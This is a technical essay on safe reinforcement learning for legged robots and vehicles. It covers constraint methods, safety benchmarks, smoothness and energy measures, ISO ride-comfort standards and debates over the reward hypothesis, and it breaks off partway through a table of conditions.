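Suppose a robot has two gaits. The fast gait earns 6 points per step and breaks a speed limit on every step, while the slow gait earns 3 points per step and never breaks it. The fast gait scores better as long as the penalty per violation is below 3. If the penalty starts at 0 and $\eta$ is 0.001, each round of fast running has 1,000 violations and raises the penalty by 0.975. After four rounds the penalty is 3.9, and the robot switches to the slow gait. The penalty then falls by only 0.025 per round, so the fast gait scores better again after about 36 rounds.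 From then on, the robot runs fast in one round out of 40. The average over those 40 rounds is exactly 25 violations per round, but the controller in any single round has either 0 or 1,000.

Real robots have gaits in between, and training changes a controller gradually, so the swings are usually smaller, but they still occur. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that multiplier methods were more often far above or far below the limit during training than a method that corrects each update to the controller directly. A large $\eta$ makes the swings worse, and a small one slows training. Setting the multiplier with a PID controller, a standard feedback rule from control engineering, has reduced the swings. The rule uses the current excess cost, its accumulated total and its rate of change. A designer still has to measure the cost of the exact network that will run the robot,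 because an average over training may include controllers on both sides of the limit.

### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Safety Gym has three simulated robots, including a four-legged one called Doggo. They have to reach goals, press buttons or push a box in a cluttered space whose layout changes every episode. The cost rises when a robot touches or enters something forbidden. Ray and colleagues used PPO, a common learning method, as their reference and gave it no information about the cost. Averaged over 18 tasks, adding a multiplier to PPO reduced the amount by which it exceeded the limit to 2.6 per cent of plain PPO's, but also reduced its return to 24 per cent. On the Doggo tasks, the version with the multiplier earned a return of about zero. Plain PPO could teach Doggo to walk to its goals, so the difficulty was learning to walk and to avoid obstacles at the same time.

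Safety-Gymnasium, the 2023 successor, adds tasks in which the familiar running robots must stay below a speed cap. The cost is 1 on every step in which the robot exceeds the cap. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity*, a page of its documentation, each cap is half the top speed that PPO reached after a million training steps. The current caps include 0.74 metres per second for Hopper and 3.21 for HalfCheetah. Ji and colleagues reported these averages, with a cost limit of 25:

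| Robot | PPO: return | PPO: cost | PPO with multiplier: return | PPO with multiplier: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,900 | 944 | 3,222 | 5 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,014 | 933 | 3,025 | 0 |
| Hopper | 2,378 | 543 | 1,348 | 22 |
| Humanoid | 9,118 | 960 | 6,587 | 19 |
| Walker2d | 6,312 | 900 | 2,757 | 5 |

PPO's high costs are weak evidence of how dangerous its controllers were. It earned reward for speed, and the benchmark's designers set the speed caps at half the speed it normally reaches, so a high cost was almost inevitable. But the returns don't reveal the violations. A Humanoid score of 9,118 looks excellent, although the robot exceeded the cap on about 96 per cent of its steps.

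The returns also understate how much the robots slowed down. Humanoid's return is only 28 per cent lower with the multiplier because about 5,000 points of each score are the survival bonus. If both robots stayed upright for whole episodes, the reward formula implies that the average speed fell by about 60 per cent, from about 3.3 to 1.3 metres per second. This estimate ignores the penalty for commands.

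A low cost can be misleading too. In one navigation task with many obstacles, the Ant robot trained with PPO had a return of 86 and a cost of 166. Adding the multiplier reduced the cost to 0, but it also reduced the return to 1. A robot that barely moves rarely hits anything, so a designer should calculate both the cost and the reward of standing still.

Methods designed to respect a safety limit sometimes exceed it. In Ji and colleagues' results on the speed tasks, four of the 48 combinations of method and robot had an average cost above the limit, although they write that every method stayed within it. The highest cost among the four was 60, on Humanoid.

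### What an average limit hides

A controller with no violations in 95 per cent of its episodes and a cost of 500 in the other 5 per cent has an average cost of $0.05\times500=25$, so it meets the limit. If the cost counts the steps in which the robot presses against a person, the robot does this in one episode out of every 20, for half of that episode. A controller with a cost of 30 in every episode fails the same limit, although many people would prefer standing next to it to standing next to the first.

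Ray and colleagues mention several stricter kinds of limit. A *chance constraint* restricts how often an episode's cost may reach a given level. *Conditional value at risk* is the average cost of the worst episodes, for instance the worst 5 per cent. A limit can also apply separately to every state the robot may be in, and the strictest version forbids any violation at any step. With some illustrative thresholds, the limits give different verdicts:

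| Limit | Cost of 25 in every episode | Cost of 0 in 95%, 500 in 5% | Cost of 30 in every episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost of at most 25 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| At most 1% of episodes with a cost of 100 or more | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Average of at most 50 in the worst 5% of episodes | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| No violation at any step | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The right type of limit depends on how the harm occurs. An average limit suits gradual wear, because 500 steps of overload may do much the same damage whether or not they are consecutive. If a motor overheats after a long overload, the designer needs to limit the bad episodes. If a single step can cause harm, such as hitting someone, only a limit on every step is adequate.

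Stricter limits take more episodes to test. Because 5 per cent of the controller's episodes are bad, a test of ten episodes would miss them about 60 per cent of the time, and a designer needs 59 episodes to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of episodes are bad, the designer needs about 300 episodes with no bad ones. Trials cannot show that a violation never happens. Ruling out violations requires a proof, or a separate program that checks each command and replaces it with the closest one it predicts to be safe. Both depend on an accurate model of the robot.

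### Tempting policies and disturbed sensors

*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) defines a *tempting* policy as one with a higher return than any policy that meets the limit. Every tempting policy therefore breaks the limit. The fast Ant in the speed-cap results is almost certainly an example.

They also prove that when tempting policies exist, the best permitted policy has an average cost exactly at the limit, as long as it can switch between behaviours. For example, suppose one behaviour earns 3,000 points at a cost of 15, and a tempting one earns 6,000 at a cost of 900. A controller that randomly chooses the tempting behaviour in 1.1 per cent of episodes has an average cost of just under 25 and earns about 33 more points on average than one that never does. The best controller under an average limit can therefore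 have rare but very bad episodes.

A small error can also push a controller at the limit over it. Liu and colleagues studied adversaries that add small errors to the sensor readings, chosen to do as much harm as possible. One adversary raised the cost directly, and another raised the reward. If the return rises above that of the best permitted policy, the cost must be over the limit, but an operator who monitors only the return will see an improvement. In simulated control tasks, both adversaries made controllers trained with a safety limit behave unsafely, while older attacks, which lower the reward, did not always succeed. Shi and colleagues later had similar trouble when they tried to make a robot fall by lowering its reward.

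Like Shi and colleagues' tests, these experiments don't show how often failures would occur in normal use, but they do suggest leaving a margin. Liu and colleagues derived an upper bound on the extra cost, and this bound grows with the size of the sensor error and with how sharply the controller's commands respond to it. Training against their two adversaries made controllers better at staying within the limit. A simpler way to leave a margin is to train with a stricter limit than necessary, say 10 instead of 25, and then measure the cost again under the disturbances from the robustness tests. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) provides a benchmark for this kind of combined test, with explicit constraints and repeatable disturbances to the commands, the measurements and the robot's inertia.

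### COP-Q: more caution about safety than about reward

Some newer methods change how a controller learns about safety. Soft actor-critic and similar methods use networks called *critics* to predict the total reward that will follow a command. Training favours commands with high predictions, even when those predictions are too high. A common correction is to use several critics and lower the prediction when they disagree.

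With separate predictions for safety and reward, this correction can go wrong in two ways. Lowering each prediction independently can make the method so pessimistic that it learns slowly. Lowering only the combined prediction may leave the safety prediction too high. Li, Zanger and colleagues (2026), in *COP-Q*, proposed a correction that deals with safety first. When safety and reward have equal weight, the corrected predictions are

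$$Q_s=\mu_s-\frac{\beta}{\sqrt2}\,\sigma_s,\qquad Q_r=\mu_r-\frac{\beta}{\sqrt2}\left(\rho+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\right)\sigma_r.$$

The subscripts $s$ and $r$ stand for safety and reward, $\mu$ is the critics' average prediction, $\sigma$ is how much they disagree, and $\beta$ sets the overall caution. $\rho$ is the correlation between the two predictions. It affects only the reward, so it never makes the method less cautious about safety. On Humanoid, the average correlation was −0.41, which makes the bracket about 0.5 and halves the correction to the reward.

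Li and colleagues counted the falls in 1,000 test episodes, averaged over ten random seeds, and compared COP-Q with three other ways of correcting the predictions:

| Robot | COP-Q | Best alternative | Worst alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 7 | 16 | 253 |
| Walker2d | 13 | 19 | 88 |
| Ant | 23 | 21 | 31 |
| Humanoid | 31 | 912 | 970 |

The alternatives to COP-Q fell in more than 90 per cent of Humanoid episodes, so they had not learned to stay up. The result is therefore stronger evidence of faster learning on a difficult task than of greater safety in a competent walker. The "safety" signal in this experiment was the survival bonus plus forward speed, and the "reward" was only the penalty for effort, so COP-Q prioritised staying up and moving fast over saving energy. When Li and colleagues used the survival bonus alone as the safety signal, COP-Q was no safer than a method with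 independent corrections, and its training became unstable on Hopper and Humanoid.

COP-Q also did well on tasks with a cost limit. On the speed-cap tasks, its cost ended below or close to the limit. On the navigation tasks, it stayed within the limit of 10 per episode. Two methods that were more cautious had almost no cost there, but their returns were much lower than COP-Q's.

### Safe-CRL: learning from one bit

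The robots in *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) have to reach a commanded position and stay there. The only safety information that the learning method, Safe-CRL, receives is whether the episode ended in a failure, such as a fall.

Safe-CRL builds on contrastive reinforcement learning, which doesn't need a reward formula. Contrastive reinforcement learning learns from recordings of the robot which commands tend to lead to which places. The standard version doesn't account for how long the robot survives, so two commands that both take the robot to its goal can get similar scores even if one makes it fall immediately afterwards.

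Safe-CRL trains an extra network to predict survival. A recording in which the robot fails after $L$ further steps counts as

$$Z=1-\gamma^{L},\qquad \gamma=0.99,$$

which is 0.10 for 10 steps, 0.63 for 100 and 0.99 for 500. The method adds the logarithm of the predicted $Z$ to each command's score. A command that usually leads to a fall within 10 steps loses about 2.3, while one followed by 500 safe steps loses almost nothing.

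Li and colleagues compared this with the standard version on 12 simulated tasks, using five random seeds. For the ten tasks with Ant and Humanoid, they made falls more likely by reducing the ground's friction coefficient from 1.0 to 0.6, and they weakened Humanoid's motors. Some tasks also had pitfalls, areas that end the episode when the robot enters them. Four of the results show the range, with the standard version's figure before each arrow and Safe-CRL's after it:

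| Task | Steps at the goal | Steps survived, out of 1,000 | Episodes that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Goal | 277 → 684 | 422 → 911 | 87% → 81% |
| Ant Big Maze | 122 → 371 | 300 → 768 | 62% → 52% |
| Humanoid Goal | 22 → 266 | 146 → 386 | 61% → 79% |
| Humanoid Big Pitfall | 8 → 474 | 112 → 647 | 31% → 67% |

The robots survived longer in all 12 tasks. But in five of those tasks, all with Ant, the number of episodes in which they reached the goal fell. Measuring the time spent at the goal would not have revealed this drop.

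Humanoid was still far from safe. An episode ends only at a failure or after 1,000 steps, so an average survival of 386 steps means that at least 61 per cent of the Humanoid Goal episodes ended in a failure. Training and testing also used the same slippery ground, so the experiment doesn't show how the robots would handle an unexpected change in friction. Safe-CRL can't learn about violations that don't end the episode, such as briefly exceeding a speed limit.

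### Cost functions are proxies too

Critics often object that somebody still has to write the cost function, which can be as faulty as a reward. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that constraints only move the problem from one formula to another. In the easier goal-reaching tasks of their own benchmark, the cost function does not penalize the robot for knocking over a fragile vase. In the speed-cap tasks, the cost on each step is 1 whether the robot exceeds the cap by a centimetre per second or by 3 metres per second. A HalfCheetah that slides on its back below the cap has a cost of 0.

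A safety limit can make gaps in the cost function more important. Once the limit blocks one way of earning more reward, training will favour any other way that the cost function misses, including harmful ones.

In reply, Ray and colleagues point out that methods for learning a reward function from human judgements can also learn a cost function. They expect a rule such as "do not hit a person" to remain useful when the robot's task changes, while a reward for one task may be useless for another. This is plausible, but they present it as a conjecture and didn't test it.

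Counting violations separately is useful even if the cost function is incomplete, because it keeps a known kind of violation visible however high the return is. In Bora's study, a cost of 1 for each step in which any joint is at its limit would have recorded the humanoid's twisted waist on every step, despite the high reward. Nobody would have had to foresee a problem with the waist, because the same rule covers every joint, and the robot's design files usually list the limits.

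## Measuring smoothness, energy use and human comfort

A controller can stay within every safety limit and still wear out the robot's gears, drain its battery and disturb people nearby. Standard rewards address these problems, if at all, through a small penalty on large motor commands. That penalty depends on the square of the command, so a command that flips between 1 and −1 at every step, making the robot rattle, is penalized no more than one that stays at 1.

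### Formulas for smoothness and energy

*Jerk* is the rate at which acceleration changes. If $a_t$ is the acceleration at step $t$ and $\Delta t$ is the length of a step,

$$j_t=\frac{a_t-a_{t-1}}{\Delta t}.$$

A bus that brakes steadily has little jerk until it stops, when the deceleration suddenly disappears and the passengers lurch.

Jerk describes how the body moves. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, measure the smoothness of the commands themselves by averaging the squared change between successive commands, $\lVert u_t-u_{t-1}\rVert^2$. For a single motor, this average is 0 for the steady command above and 4 for the flipping one.

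Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a measure based on frequency. A Fourier transform splits the command signal into oscillations of different frequencies, and the score is

$$S=\frac{2}{n f_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n}M_i f_i,$$

where $M_i$ is the amplitude of the oscillation at frequency $f_i$, $n$ is the number of frequencies and $f_s$ is the number of commands per second. Fast oscillations count for more, so a higher score means rougher commands. It is safest to compare scores only within one experiment. For Ant controllers trained with PPO, Mysore and colleagues report about 0.006, while Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, report 1.5 from the same formula.

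For energy, the mechanical power at a joint is its torque $\tau_i$ times its turning speed $\omega_i$. Adding this up over all joints and time steps gives the energy $E$, and dividing by the robot's weight and the distance $d$ gives the *cost of transport*:

$$P=\sum_i|\tau_i\,\omega_i|,\qquad E=\sum_t P_t\,\Delta t,\qquad \text{cost of transport}=\frac{E}{mgd}.$$

The cost of transport has no unit, so it can be used to compare robots of different sizes. A 15-kilogram robot whose joints use 120 watts on average while it walks at 1 metre per second has a cost of transport of $120/(15\times9.81)$, or about 0.8. The formula doesn't work for a robot that stands still, because it divides by the distance travelled, which is zero. Mechanical power also leaves out the heat produced by a motor that holds a bent knee in place, because the joint isn't turning. On a real robot, battery current is a better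 guide to energy use.

### Controllers that use only full power

A *bang-bang* controller switches only between a machine's extreme commands. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, modified four learning methods so that each motor could receive only its largest or smallest command. They tested the resulting controllers on Control Suite tasks, including the cheetah, the walker, a four-legged robot and the humanoid. The bang-bang controllers generally scored as well as the normal ones.

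Many of the normal controllers had also learned to use mostly extreme commands, especially on the walker and the four-legged robot. Extreme commands might have scored well only because they help a robot explore during training. To check this, Seyde and colleagues trained bang-bang controllers to imitate normal ones that had already been trained. The imitators did well on every task tested except the humanoid.

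Optimal control theory offers an explanation. Over a short time step, the effect of a command $u$ on future reward is roughly proportional to $u$. Call the reward gained per unit of command $\varphi$. If commands cost nothing, the controller should maximise $\varphi u$ with $u$ between −1 and 1, and the answer is always one of the two extremes unless $\varphi$ is exactly zero. With a penalty of $cu^2$, the best command is

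$$u^*=\frac{\varphi}{2c},$$

cut off at −1 and 1. The motor therefore runs below its limit only when $\varphi$ is between $-2c$ and $2c$. On Hopper, where $c$ is 0.001, that means only when the command makes almost no difference to the reward.

On a real machine, such commands strain the motors and gears. Heating in an electric motor grows with the square of the current, so full torque in either direction produces the most heat. Each reversal also makes the gear teeth separate and strike each other on the other side. A controller that sends 50 commands per second could reverse a motor 180,000 times an hour. The standard benchmark robots are simulated without gear play or motor temperature, so neither effect changes the score.

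The robustness tests in the earlier section might not reveal the problem either. Seyde and colleagues found that the two kinds of controller performed about equally well when the robots' mass and friction were changed and sensor noise and delays were added. They suggest that the robot's own inertia smooths out the switching. This smoothing protects the gait, but the gears still have to transmit every reversal.

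Adding penalties to the reward helps only partly. When Seyde and colleagues penalised both large commands and changes in the command, the commands became gentler, but the four-legged robot scored lower on the original reward. On tasks where reward was rare, a penalty on large commands stopped the normal controllers from exploring, and their return was zero. The bang-bang controllers, which couldn't reduce their effort, solved the same tasks.

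### Smoothing learned commands

Mysore and colleagues left the reward alone and changed how the network learns. Their method, CAPS, subtracts two terms from the quantity that training maximises:

$$J_{\text{CAPS}}=J-\lambda_T\,\lVert\pi(s_t)-\pi(s_{t+1})\rVert-\lambda_S\,\lVert\pi(s_t)-\pi(\bar s_t)\rVert.$$

Here $J$ is the usual objective, $\pi(s_t)$ is the command in state $s_t$, and $\bar s_t$ is a randomly shifted copy of that state. The $\lambda_T$ term discourages changes in the command from one step to the next. The $\lambda_S$ term makes the network give similar commands for similar readings, so a little sensor noise doesn't make the motors jump.

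They tested CAPS on a real four-rotor drone. Their comparison was Neuroflight, an earlier neural controller whose designers had tried to get smooth flight through a carefully tuned reward. It flew well in simulation, but on the real drone its commands oscillated so much that the motors could overheat. In the table, the smoothness score is $S$ multiplied by 1,000:

| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Smoothness score |
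|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional PID | 5.0 | 8.1 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 5.2 | 22.9 | 4.3 |
| CAPS | 9.3 | 4.9 | 0.16 |

CAPS used almost 80 per cent less current than Neuroflight, but its tracking error was nearly twice as large, which Mysore and colleagues considered acceptable for flight. The conventional controller was as accurate as Neuroflight and used about a third of the current, so much of CAPS's improvement came from removing a fault in Neuroflight that the conventional controller didn't have. The comparison favours Neuroflight, because its figures come from the best controller its developers had, while those for CAPS are averages over ten training runs, all of which produced a flyable drone.

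A simpler approach is to filter the commands before they reach the motors, as engineers often do with conventional controllers. Mysore and colleagues tried this on a simple tracking problem, where two filters caused some overshoot and oscillation and a third made the controller lose control completely. A filter changes how the machine responds, and a network trained without one has not learned to allow for that change.

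Later methods mostly refine the two CAPS terms. Some penalise $u_{t+1}-2u_t+u_{t-1}$ instead of the plain change, which lets a command rise or fall steadily without a penalty. Kwak and Hwang's method, ASAP, combines this with a second network output that predicts the next command from the previous state, and it penalises the difference between the prediction and the actual command. These are their average returns with PPO, with the smoothness score in brackets:

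| Robot | No smoothing | CAPS | ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,902 (1.71) | 2,362 (0.28) | 2,691 (0.18) |
| Walker2d | 2,654 (1.76) | 2,179 (0.57) | 3,128 (0.35) |
| Ant | 1,434 (1.50) | 2,185 (1.26) | 2,574 (1.09) |

The returns had standard deviations of roughly 600 to 1,200, so the smaller differences in return may be due to chance. The improvement in smoothness on Hopper and Walker2d is far too large to be due to chance. Ranking the Hopper controllers by return alone would put the one with by far the roughest commands first.

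Kobayashi and Yamanaka tested their smoothing method on a real Unitree Go2, the four-legged robot from the ball-impact test. They kept the reward's existing terms for smooth motion in every version. After full training, the extra smoothing reduced joint speeds, torques, mechanical work and the vertical acceleration of the body, while the tracking error stayed about the same. When given sudden sideways commands at double speed, the robot fell over without the extra smoothing but kept walking with it. In simulation, however, stronger smoothing lowered the score on Ant, where the reward is mostly for speed.

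*Athena-WBC* (2026) compares smoothing through the reward with smoothing through the training objective on a humanoid that imitates recorded movements. Penalties in the reward made the robot more cautious and less accurate. Without any smoothing, the robot's commands had more high-frequency energy than the baseline's on 4,309 of 4,319 test recordings. CAPS improved accuracy the most, but a later variant that penalises the second difference suppressed rapid changes in the commands more reliably. The best choice may depend on whether accuracy or wear matters more.

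### Frequency-weighted acceleration and the ISO bands

Smooth commands are good for the motors, but a rider feels only the machine's motion. ISO's *Mechanical vibration and shock* (1997), known as ISO 2631-1, is the usual standard for measuring that motion. It covers vibration from 0.5 to 80 hertz (cycles per second) for comfort and from 0.1 to 0.5 hertz for motion sickness.

People are more sensitive to some frequencies than to others, so the method multiplies each frequency in the measured acceleration by a weight before averaging. *Test and evaluation of driving comfort of rice combine harvester* gives a simple approximation to such weights. For vertical vibration the weight is 1 between 4 and 8 hertz, where people are most sensitive, $0.5\sqrt f$ between 1 and 4 hertz, and $8/f$ above 8. For horizontal vibration it is 1 between 1 and 2 hertz and $2/f$ above that. If $a_{w}(t)$ is the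 weighted acceleration in one direction over a time $T$, its root mean square (RMS), and the total over the three directions, are

$$a_{wi}=\sqrt{\frac1T\int_0^T a_{w}(t)^2\,dt},\qquad a_v=\sqrt{a_{wx}^2+a_{wy}^2+a_{wz}^2}.$$

The standard gives approximate reactions to the result:

| Weighted RMS acceleration (m/s²) | Likely reaction |
|---|---|
| Below 0.315 | Not uncomfortable |
| 0.315 to 0.63 | A little uncomfortable |
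| 0.5 to 1.0 | Fairly uncomfortable |
| 0.8 to 1.6 | Uncomfortable |
| 1.25 to 2.5 | Very uncomfortable |
| Above 2.0 | Extremely uncomfortable |

The ISO bands overlap because people differ, and their boundaries are debatable. *Does Motion Intensity Impair Cognition in HCI?* (2026) cites NASA research that put the start of discomfort at about 0.42, a third higher than the top of the lowest band. Other comfort standards use different weights and rating scales, as *Methods of Passenger Ride Comfort Evaluation* points out, so a result is hard to interpret unless the designer names the standard.

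### Equal speed scores, unequal comfort

Suppose three robots move forward at an average of 1 metre per second, and each one's speed swings by 0.05 metres per second either way:

$$v(t)=1+0.05\sin(2\pi f t).$$

The only difference is the frequency $f$ of the swings. Over whole cycles, all three spend the same share of time at every speed. Any reward based only on speed therefore gives them the same score, and so does the bell-shaped reward for keeping to a commanded speed. The peak acceleration is $2\pi f\times0.05$ and the peak jerk is $(2\pi f)^2\times0.05$. With the approximate horizontal weights, the results are:

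| | 1 Hz | 4 Hz | 16 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed (m/s) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Peak acceleration (m/s²) | 0.31 | 1.26 | 5.03 |
| Peak jerk (m/s³) | 2.0 | 32 | 505 |
| Weighted RMS acceleration (m/s²) | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| ISO band | Not uncomfortable | A little uncomfortable | A little uncomfortable |

The comfort measure separates the 1-hertz robot from the 4-hertz one, but it rates the 4-hertz and 16-hertz robots equally because, above 2 hertz, the weight it gives to acceleration falls as fast as the acceleration rises. The 16-hertz robot has 16 times the jerk of the 4-hertz one and would probably be much harder on its gears and on anything it carries. A designer who wants to protect both the passenger and the machine also needs to measure jerk or command changes.

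### Passengers

The two kinds of measure can also disagree in realistic situations. Manzour, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction*, simulated a self-driving car when another car cuts in front of it. They compared late braking, early braking and a lane change over the three seconds before the late-braking car crashed:

| | Late braking | Early braking | Lane change |
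|---|---|---|---|
| Peak deceleration (m/s²) | 6.4 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| RMS jerk (m/s³) | 4.7 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Weighted RMS acceleration (m/s²) | 1.52 | 1.42 | 0.53 |

Early braking reduced jerk by 59 per cent but weighted acceleration by only 7 per cent. According to the ISO bands, a passenger would hardly notice the improvement, but that seems unlikely. The figures come from one representative run of each strategy.

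Weighted acceleration also depends on the length of the measurement. If the car that braked early then drove perfectly smoothly for 57 seconds, its weighted acceleration over the whole minute would be $1.42\times\sqrt{3/60}$, or 0.32, almost low enough for the "not uncomfortable" band. The designer should therefore also report the worst few seconds.

Designers already use the ISO bands for machines other than road vehicles. *Controller design and experimental evaluation of a motorised assistance* (2022) describes a motorised lift for moving frail patients, with a target acceleration below 0.315 metres per second squared. The lift rolls along the floor, so its motion is fairly similar to a vehicle's.

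The bands may not suit a machine that walks. When a person walks at two steps per second, their torso rises and falls by about 4 centimetres with each step. That is a 2-hertz vibration with a peak acceleration of $(4\pi)^2\times0.02$, or 3.2 metres per second squared. The approximate vertical weight at 2 hertz is 0.71, so the weighted RMS is about 1.6, at the top of the "uncomfortable" band. Yet people walk for hours without complaint, probably because they produce the motion themselves and their muscles prepare for each step. Someone riding on a walking robot can't prepare in the same way, but may still get used to a regular rhythm. Only tests with riders would show which bands are appropriate.

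Robots with wheels on their legs can avoid much of this motion. In *LocoSusp*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained such a robot to use its legs like a car's suspension. They point out that a robot can cross rough ground successfully while its body shakes too much for a camera or a load. Their objective therefore penalises vertical acceleration, vertical jerk and tilt as well as errors in following commands. The method reduced vibration in simulation and on a real robot. The robot carried equipment but no people, so the results don't show whether a passenger would find the ride comfortable.

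Simulators seldom include the passenger. Manzour and colleagues assume that passengers experience the same acceleration as the car, although a seat and a body absorb some vibrations and amplify others. A rider can also affect the machine. *Control Design for a Rideable Animatronic Two-Wheeled Robot with Quadruped Form* (2026) describes a robot whose riders must lean the opposite way from a motorcyclist in a turn, and leaves measuring the rider's effect on the controller to future work.

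Even measurements from a real person may not apply to other people. In *Network-Wide GIS Mapping of Cycling Vibration Comfort*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the ISO method to rate 30 road segments for cyclists, but all their measurements came from one experienced 25-year-old rider. They also placed the sensor at the handlebar, although the standard covers whole-body vibration. Their map may still rank the roads correctly, but it is weak evidence of how an older or less experienced cyclist would feel.

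### People who wear a robot

An exoskeleton or a powered prosthesis pushes on its wearer through straps or a socket, so pressure and timing matter more than whole-body vibration. If an exoskeleton applies a torque of 20 newton-metres at the knee through a cuff 0.25 metres below the joint, the cuff presses on the shin with a force of $20/0.25$, or 80 newtons. If the controller reverses the torque from one command to the next, the force changes by 160 newtons within a fiftieth of a second. The wearer's torso may hardly move, so an accelerometer there could still give a comfortable ISO rating.

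Better measures for a wearer are the peak force at each cuff, how quickly that force changes, and the delay between the wearer's movement and the robot's help. Help that arrives a tenth of a second late may push against a leg that is already swinging back. Researchers can also measure the wearer's oxygen use to see whether the robot saves effort, and ask about pain or fatigue. Standard locomotion benchmarks can't provide any of these measurements because they don't model skin, muscle or a person's reaction to being pushed.

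### People near a walking robot

Noise can be the main annoyance for people who share a room with a walking robot. Owners of aibo, Sony's small robot dog, complained that it walked too loudly. In *Learning Quiet Walking for a Small Home Robot*, Watanabe, Miki and colleagues (2025) trained a quieter controller for it in simulation. The simulator couldn't reproduce the sound of footsteps, so they used the speed at which a foot hits the floor as a proxy. The energy of an impact grows with the square of this speed, and some of that energy becomes sound.

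The new controller had an average contact speed of 0.123 metres per second in simulation, compared with 0.417 for an ordinary learned controller, which means about 91 per cent less impact energy for the same moving mass. The researchers then recorded the real robot with a microphone in its head, about 10 centimetres from the feet. At each walking speed they compared, the new controller was quieter than the ordinary learned one and both of Sony's own controllers, one of which was designed for quiet walking. Contact speed was therefore a useful proxy for noise on the real robot. However, the researchers didn't ask owners to listen, and one sound can be more annoying than another of the same measured loudness.

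A strong noise penalty made it hard for the robot to learn to walk, because a robot makes the least noise when it stands still. Watanabe and colleagues therefore started training with a weak penalty on contact speed and made it five times as large once the robot followed its speed commands well enough. When they used the full penalty from the start, the robot never learned to walk. It also stopped walking when they removed the foot sensors, which the controller used to time the stiffening of each leg to support the body.

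Of the controllers compared, the quiet one was the worst at climbing slopes. The ordinary learned controller, which was the loudest, climbed the steepest slope, at 7 degrees. Training the quiet controller on rougher simulated ground, with a maximum height of 3 centimetres instead of 1, brought its climbing close to that of the ordinary one. It became somewhat louder but was still the third quietest.

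## Combining several requirements into one judgement

An aibo owner choosing between the quiet controller and one that climbs better has to weigh how much the noise bothers them against how often the robot has to climb. A designer who has run all the tests described so far has to weigh perhaps ten measurements per controller, and few controllers will come first on all of them.

A benchmark judges a controller by adding up its rewards into a single score. Critics sometimes confuse the claim that current scores don't cover all the requirements with the much stronger claim that no single score could. The first claim is easy to defend, because the standard reward formulas leave out most of the requirements a control designer would list.

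### The reward hypothesis and its critics

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, from 2004, holds that we can describe any goal as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue that maximising even a simple reward in a rich environment takes many of the abilities associated with intelligence. For example, a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would need to recognise dirty utensils, handle them and perhaps persuade children to make less mess. AlphaZero, a game-playing program rewarded only according to whether it won or lost, learned to balance attack and defence in Go.

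Silver and colleagues distinguish their claim from Sutton's, but they write that one reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk.

Their argument covers the requirements that help a walking robot collect reward. A robot rewarded for speed learns to balance, because falling slows it down, but the reward doesn't train it to walk quietly. They also suggest that many different rewards would lead to similar abilities. Even if that is true, equally able robots can differ in ways that matter to a designer, such as how much they shake a passenger.

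Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that most real tasks involve conflicting objectives, and that a learning method should receive a separate reward for each. They pointed out that weighted sums cannot reach some of the available compromises. They also made two practical arguments that would hold even if a perfect single reward existed. First, if an owner moves from a house to a flat and noise starts to matter more, a method that learned about noise separately can adapt quickly, while one trained only on the total has to learn again. Second, separate rewards make it easier to find out which trade-off the controller made after an accident has happened.

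### Goals that no reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some goals cannot be expressed by a *Markov* reward, which depends only on what is happening now and not on the history. In their simplest example, the goal is for a robot on a grid to always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

Similarly, a robot in a corridor might need to be predictable by always passing people on the left or always passing them on the right. If a reward makes both habits optimal, then left and right are equally good each time the robot meets someone. A robot that passes one person on the left and the next on the right therefore earns just as much, so the reward does not express the goal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule that a set of policies can be exactly the optimal ones only if we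 can describe the set by listing the allowed commands for each state separately.

The designer can solve the corridor problem by adding the robot's first choice of side to its state and penalizing a change of side. Similarly, if the designer encourages smoothness by penalizing changes in the command, the state has to include the previous command because the penalty depends on it.

Abel and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They tried it on random goals in very small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some goals had no suitable reward, and the share of such goals grew when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The algorithm works only for finite environments, so it can't be applied directly to a simulated walker, which has continuous positions and speeds.

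Another result is that a goal may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A designer who trains a controller under varied physics, using the same reward formula on dry and icy floors, therefore can't assume that it expresses the same goal on each.

If the goal is to follow one particular policy, a reward that expresses it always exists. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) defines it as +1 when the command matches that policy and −1 when it doesn't. This is little help to a designer, because writing the reward requires already having the controller.

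### Five conditions for a single reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from a person's preferences between possible histories of the robot, including gambles between them. They proved that a Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if five conditions hold:

| Condition | What it requires of the designer |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two outcomes, prefer one or be indifferent |
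| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | Keep the same preference between A and B when each comes with the same chance of C |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, accept some gamble between A and C as exactly as good as B |
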